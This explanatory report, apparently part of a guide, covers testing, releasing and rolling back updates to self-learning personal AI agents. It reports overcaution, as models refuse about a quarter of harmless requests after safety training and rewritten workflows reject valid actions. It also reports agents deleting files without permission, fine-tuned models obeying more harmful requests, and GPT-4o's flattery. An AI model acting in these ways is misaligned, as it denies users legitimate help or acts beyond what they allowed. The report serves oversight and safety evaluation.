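If reviewers find no harmful trajectories in a sample of 300, the upper limit on the harmful share is about 1%, which still allows 200 in 20,000. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 20 in 20,000 would take a clean sample of about 3,000. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action. If they notice only half, the limit for 300 trajectories doubles to about 2%, or 400 in 20,000.

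### What an update can damage

After training, the developer should test the agent's performance on the user's own tasks, its general ability, and whether it still refuses and asks permission when it should, because an update can improve one of these and damage another.

Models often forget skills they don't practise. Kongsilp also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter agent only on conversations that had really succeeded. It practised airline and retail tasks, and about three quarters of the successes were on airline tasks. After 30 days, its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. There were only three runs, so the airline gain may be noise, but the telecom score also fell in all three runs of a smaller agent. A personal agent that handles email every day and invoices once a quarter could get worse at invoices in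 the same way, and its owner might not notice for months.

Agents can also forget without any change to their weights. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite an agent's workflow to improve it on complex tasks. The workflow gained more and more checking steps, some of which rejected valid actions. With GPT-5.1 doing the rewriting, the agent completed 41.8% of simple tasks. It completed 52.8% when the instructions for each rewrite included the original workflow's core goals and limits. The second agent also did better on the complex tasks (33.4% against 23.9%), so protecting old skills didn't hinder new ones.

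*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting in robot-control models that learned a series of tasks through reinforcement learning. This is partly because fine-tuning on examples can push a model towards actions to which it originally gave very low probability, whereas reinforcement learning tends to keep it closer to its original behaviour. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), the training score eventually collapsed to zero in every run, and adding a penalty for moving away from the original model prevented this. A large shift in a model's predictions from the original's is therefore a warning sign that takes little compute to measure, though it doesn't show whether the change is good or bad.

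Harmless training can also weaken a model's caution, as in the experiments on misevolution. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found this in agents trained on ordinary tasks, even as they got better at them. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026), Llama-3-8B learned to write code, summarise German texts and answer science questions, one after another. The share of harmful requests it obeyed rose from 5.8% to 33.5% on average. The order of the tasks also mattered. After training on science questions, the share rose to only 10.4% when they came first, but averaged 47.7% when they came last. An update that was safe on one version of a model may therefore be unsafe on a later one.

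Standard refusal tests check whether a model refuses requests such as help with cybercrime. A model can pass them all and still delete a backup without asking, so a personal agent also needs permission tests. These could pair a request to delete old backups with a request to free some disk space, each run in a copy of the same folder. The agent should delete the backups after the first request but ask before deleting them after the second, and a program can check whether the files are still there.

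Fixed prompts can also make an agent look safer than it is. Before Fallah and colleagues trained their agent to follow its operator's rules, it followed them 54.3% of the time on fixed prompts, but only 27.2% of the time when another model adapted its attacks to the agent's replies.

### How many test prompts are enough

Suppose the old version correctly refuses or asks first on 99% of test prompts and the new one on 95%. Harmful or unauthorised actions would then be five times as common. With 200 prompts per version, the difference divided by its standard error is

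$$z = \frac{0.99-0.95}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.99 \times 0.01}{200}+\dfrac{0.95 \times 0.05}{200}}} \approx 2.4.$$

Statisticians usually treat a *z* above 1.96 as unlikely to be chance, so the test usually detects the fall. With 50 prompts per version, *z* is only about 1.2, and the test usually misses it.

Actual results vary around these values, so the test can miss the fall. With 200 prompts, it would detect the fall about two times in three, and with 50, about one time in five. Detecting it nine times in ten takes about 380 prompts per version.

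A test is more informative when both versions get the same prompts and the comparison focuses on those where their results differ. If the new version gets eight prompts wrong that the old one got right, and the reverse never happens, the probability of a result this one-sided arising by chance is 2 × 0.5<sup>8</sup>, or less than 1%.

The developer should also record failed attempts, because an auditor who saw only the final passing result would have no reason to doubt it. A version with the fall described above has about a one-in-three chance of passing a 200-prompt test. If the developer retrains slightly after each failure, without fixing the problem, and tests again with new prompts, at least one of three such versions will pass about 72% of the time.

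### Why small updates can drift far

Now suppose that the fall from 99% to 95% happens over 20 updates, in steps of 0.2 percentage points. On a 200-prompt test, each update would add only 0.4 mistakes on average, so nearly every version would pass when compared with the one before it. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, the whole fall would take just over four days.

Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it happens when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for software that detects a disease. They measured the share of sick people the software recognised and the share of healthy people it cleared. A new version could be up to five percentage points worse on one measure if it was better on the other.

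In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, each version scored 2.5 points lower than the previous one on one measure and 1.25 points higher on the other, and the measure that fell alternated with each update. Every version met the rule, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so 20 approved updates would lower both by 12.5 points. When the researchers compared each version only with the last approved one, the final version was significantly worse than the first on both measures.

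Comparing a damaged model with its previous version can make it look improved. In one of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's sequences, the share of harmful requests that Mistral-7B complied with rose from 52.1% in the original model to 65.4% and then 72.9%, before falling to 57.9% in the last version. That version was 15 points safer than the one before it but still less safe than the original.

The developer therefore needs a fixed reference version that has passed a thorough review. The developer should keep the version itself, not just its scores, to run it again when test prompts or tools change.

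A fixed reference also has a weakness, because once the agent has improved a lot, a new version can lose most of that improvement and still beat the reference. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the software improved at first and then alternately declined and improved. Comparing each version only with the first one worked about as badly as approving everything. Comparing it with every version approved so far kept performance much steadier. A practical rule for a personal agent would be to reject any update that does worse than the fixed reference on permission, or clearly worse than the best approved version on the user's tasks.

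### Whether safety examples preserve caution

Developers often mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this by adding 500 examples to each set of 5,000. Of these, 350 showed the model refusing a harmful request, and 150 showed it helping with a harmless one that looked suspicious. They compared this with distillation, which uses the same 500 prompts but penalises the model for moving away from the original model's predictions instead of teaching it new answers. The table shows averages over three task orders.

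| | Mistral-7B: harmful requests obeyed | Mistral-7B: harmless requests refused | Llama-3-8B: harmful requests obeyed | Llama-3-8B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Tasks and safety examples | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Tasks and distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| All three | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

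Safety examples almost eliminated harmful answers, but the models then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. On a harder set of harmless requests, Mistral-7B refused 66.4%, up from 13.0% before training. Scores on the three tasks hardly changed, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also found that adding more safety examples doesn't always make a model safer and can make it refuse harmless requests.

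Distillation mostly keeps a model's original behaviour, good or bad. This worked well for Llama-3-8B, which was already cautious, but Mistral-7B still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that a distillation method gave the best balance between safety and usefulness, including when the training data contained harmful examples.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) got a weaker result from a similar share of safety data. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a series of fields such as medicine, law and programming, and combined measures of refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias into one safety score.

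| | Start | After three updates | After five updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.4 | 43.6 | 24.9 |
| With 10% safety data | 91.4 | 64.8 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 85.2 | 81.6 |

The SafeAnchor method estimates which directions of change in the adapter matter most for safety and largely keeps training from moving in those directions. After each update, it also tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below the original model's, the updated model gets extra safety training. Comparing against the original model each time keeps small losses from adding up unnoticed. Most of the benefit came from restricting the weight changes, and the testing and extra training added only 1.5 points.

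The two studies measure safety differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Both used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and neither tested whether an agent asks before deleting a file. A personal agent's safety examples should probably include contrasting requests with and without permission, as in the experiments on thanks.

### Releasing to a few users

A new version can pass every test and still fail in ways the tests don't cover, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery. Before the new version acts for anyone, the developer can have both versions plan the same real tasks while only the old one carries them out. If the new version plans to delete twice as many files as the old one, the developer can see this before it deletes any.

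The number of users in the trial matters less than the number of tasks. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks, the developer needs about 3,000 tasks, because the chance of missing it in all of them is 0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.05. Complaints can come weeks later or not at all, so the developer should also compare the new version's deletions, payments and questions per task with the old version's, much as Cursor monitors Composer's rate of editing.

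The company should write down the stopping rule before the trial starts. Otherwise it may overlook a rise in unapproved actions because the ratings are good.

### What undoing an update restores

Switching back to the old weights takes little time if they are ready to load, but it does not undo what the faulty version did while it was running.

| What the faulty version left behind | What the developer or user still has to do |
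|---|---|
| Notes and skills | Restore the files saved with the old version, or remove the entries the faulty one wrote |
| Sent emails | Write to the recipients |
| Payments | Ask for a refund |
| Deleted files | Restore a copy, if there is one |
| Access given to other people | Withdraw it and assume they have seen the data |
| Trajectories | Take them out of the training data |
| Later versions that learned from those trajectories | Go back further and train again |

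The last two rows depend on good records. MetaClaw already marks trajectories with the version of the skill library. Adding the version of the weights would let a developer find every trajectory a faulty model produced. Otherwise, after a rollback, the restored model could learn the same fault from those trajectories.

Actions need their own way to be undone. The agent could move deleted files to a holding folder for 60 days and delay outgoing emails by a few minutes. The holding folder would have saved the phone backup, but the backup would still have taken up 41 GB unless the folder was on another disk.

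Removing an adapter is simple if the agent has only one. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, each new adapter was trained on a model that already included the earlier ones. Suppose the third of five such adapters is faulty. Removing only that one would leave the fourth and fifth on a model they were not trained on, which would be an untested combination. It is safer to return to the version after the second update and repeat the later training with clean data.

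A developer might also try to undo part of an update by averaging the old and new adapters. Halving the change in the weights doesn't necessarily halve the change in behaviour, so the averaged adapter would need the same tests as any new version. None of these studies tested averaging. The closest evidence comes from Safe LoRA, which alters parts of an update after training to bring them closer to the model's original safety training. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, it raised the safety score after three updates from 43.6 to 61.3 but lowered the score on the trained subjects from 62.7 to 57.8.

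### What an agent with one user can afford

Training a single user's agent can take little computing power. Kongsilp ran the whole cycle of work, nightly training and testing on one 24 GB graphics card, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. On a simulated shopping site, a night's training took between one and four minutes. But one person provides few examples, so each mistake has more influence. In 20 runs on that site, a separate model chose what the agent learned from by reading the user's reactions. In seven of these runs, the agent learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of the seven ended with scores between 0 and 3 out of 100.

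A small test can catch a collapse like that. With 50 prompts, it would detect a fall in correct refusals from 99% to about 80% nine times in ten. Detecting smaller losses of caution takes a longer test, which the developer could write once and send to every user's device. At five seconds per prompt, 400 prompts take 33 minutes, so the test could run overnight. It could also include ten or twenty of the user's past requests, rerun on a copy of their files with email and payments switched off.

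The tests also have to continue. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, the agent judged its own work with the help of the user's comments. Its average score rose from about 15 to 52 by the sixth day, fell back to 15 by the fourteenth, and ended the year at 5. Adapters designed to protect earlier learning didn't stop the decline, including a design that added a new adapter every two days and froze the old ones. The agent would have passed a single test after a week. Saving a copy of each night's adapter and returning to an earlier one when the score fell could have kept most of the gain. These models mostly learned to complete a purchase at all, so the same figures can't be expected for larger models and more varied work.

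One user's agent has an advantage because the software can always compare it with the fixed base model, without the adapter. If the adapter no longer clearly improves on the base model at the user's tasks, or does worse on permission, the software can remove the adapter.

Weekly updates would leave more time than nightly ones for testing and gathering evidence. For most people, though, readable notes and skills are easier to check. The software could apply a note about supplier names immediately but wait for the owner's approval before storing any rule that lets the agent delete, pay, send or share without asking.
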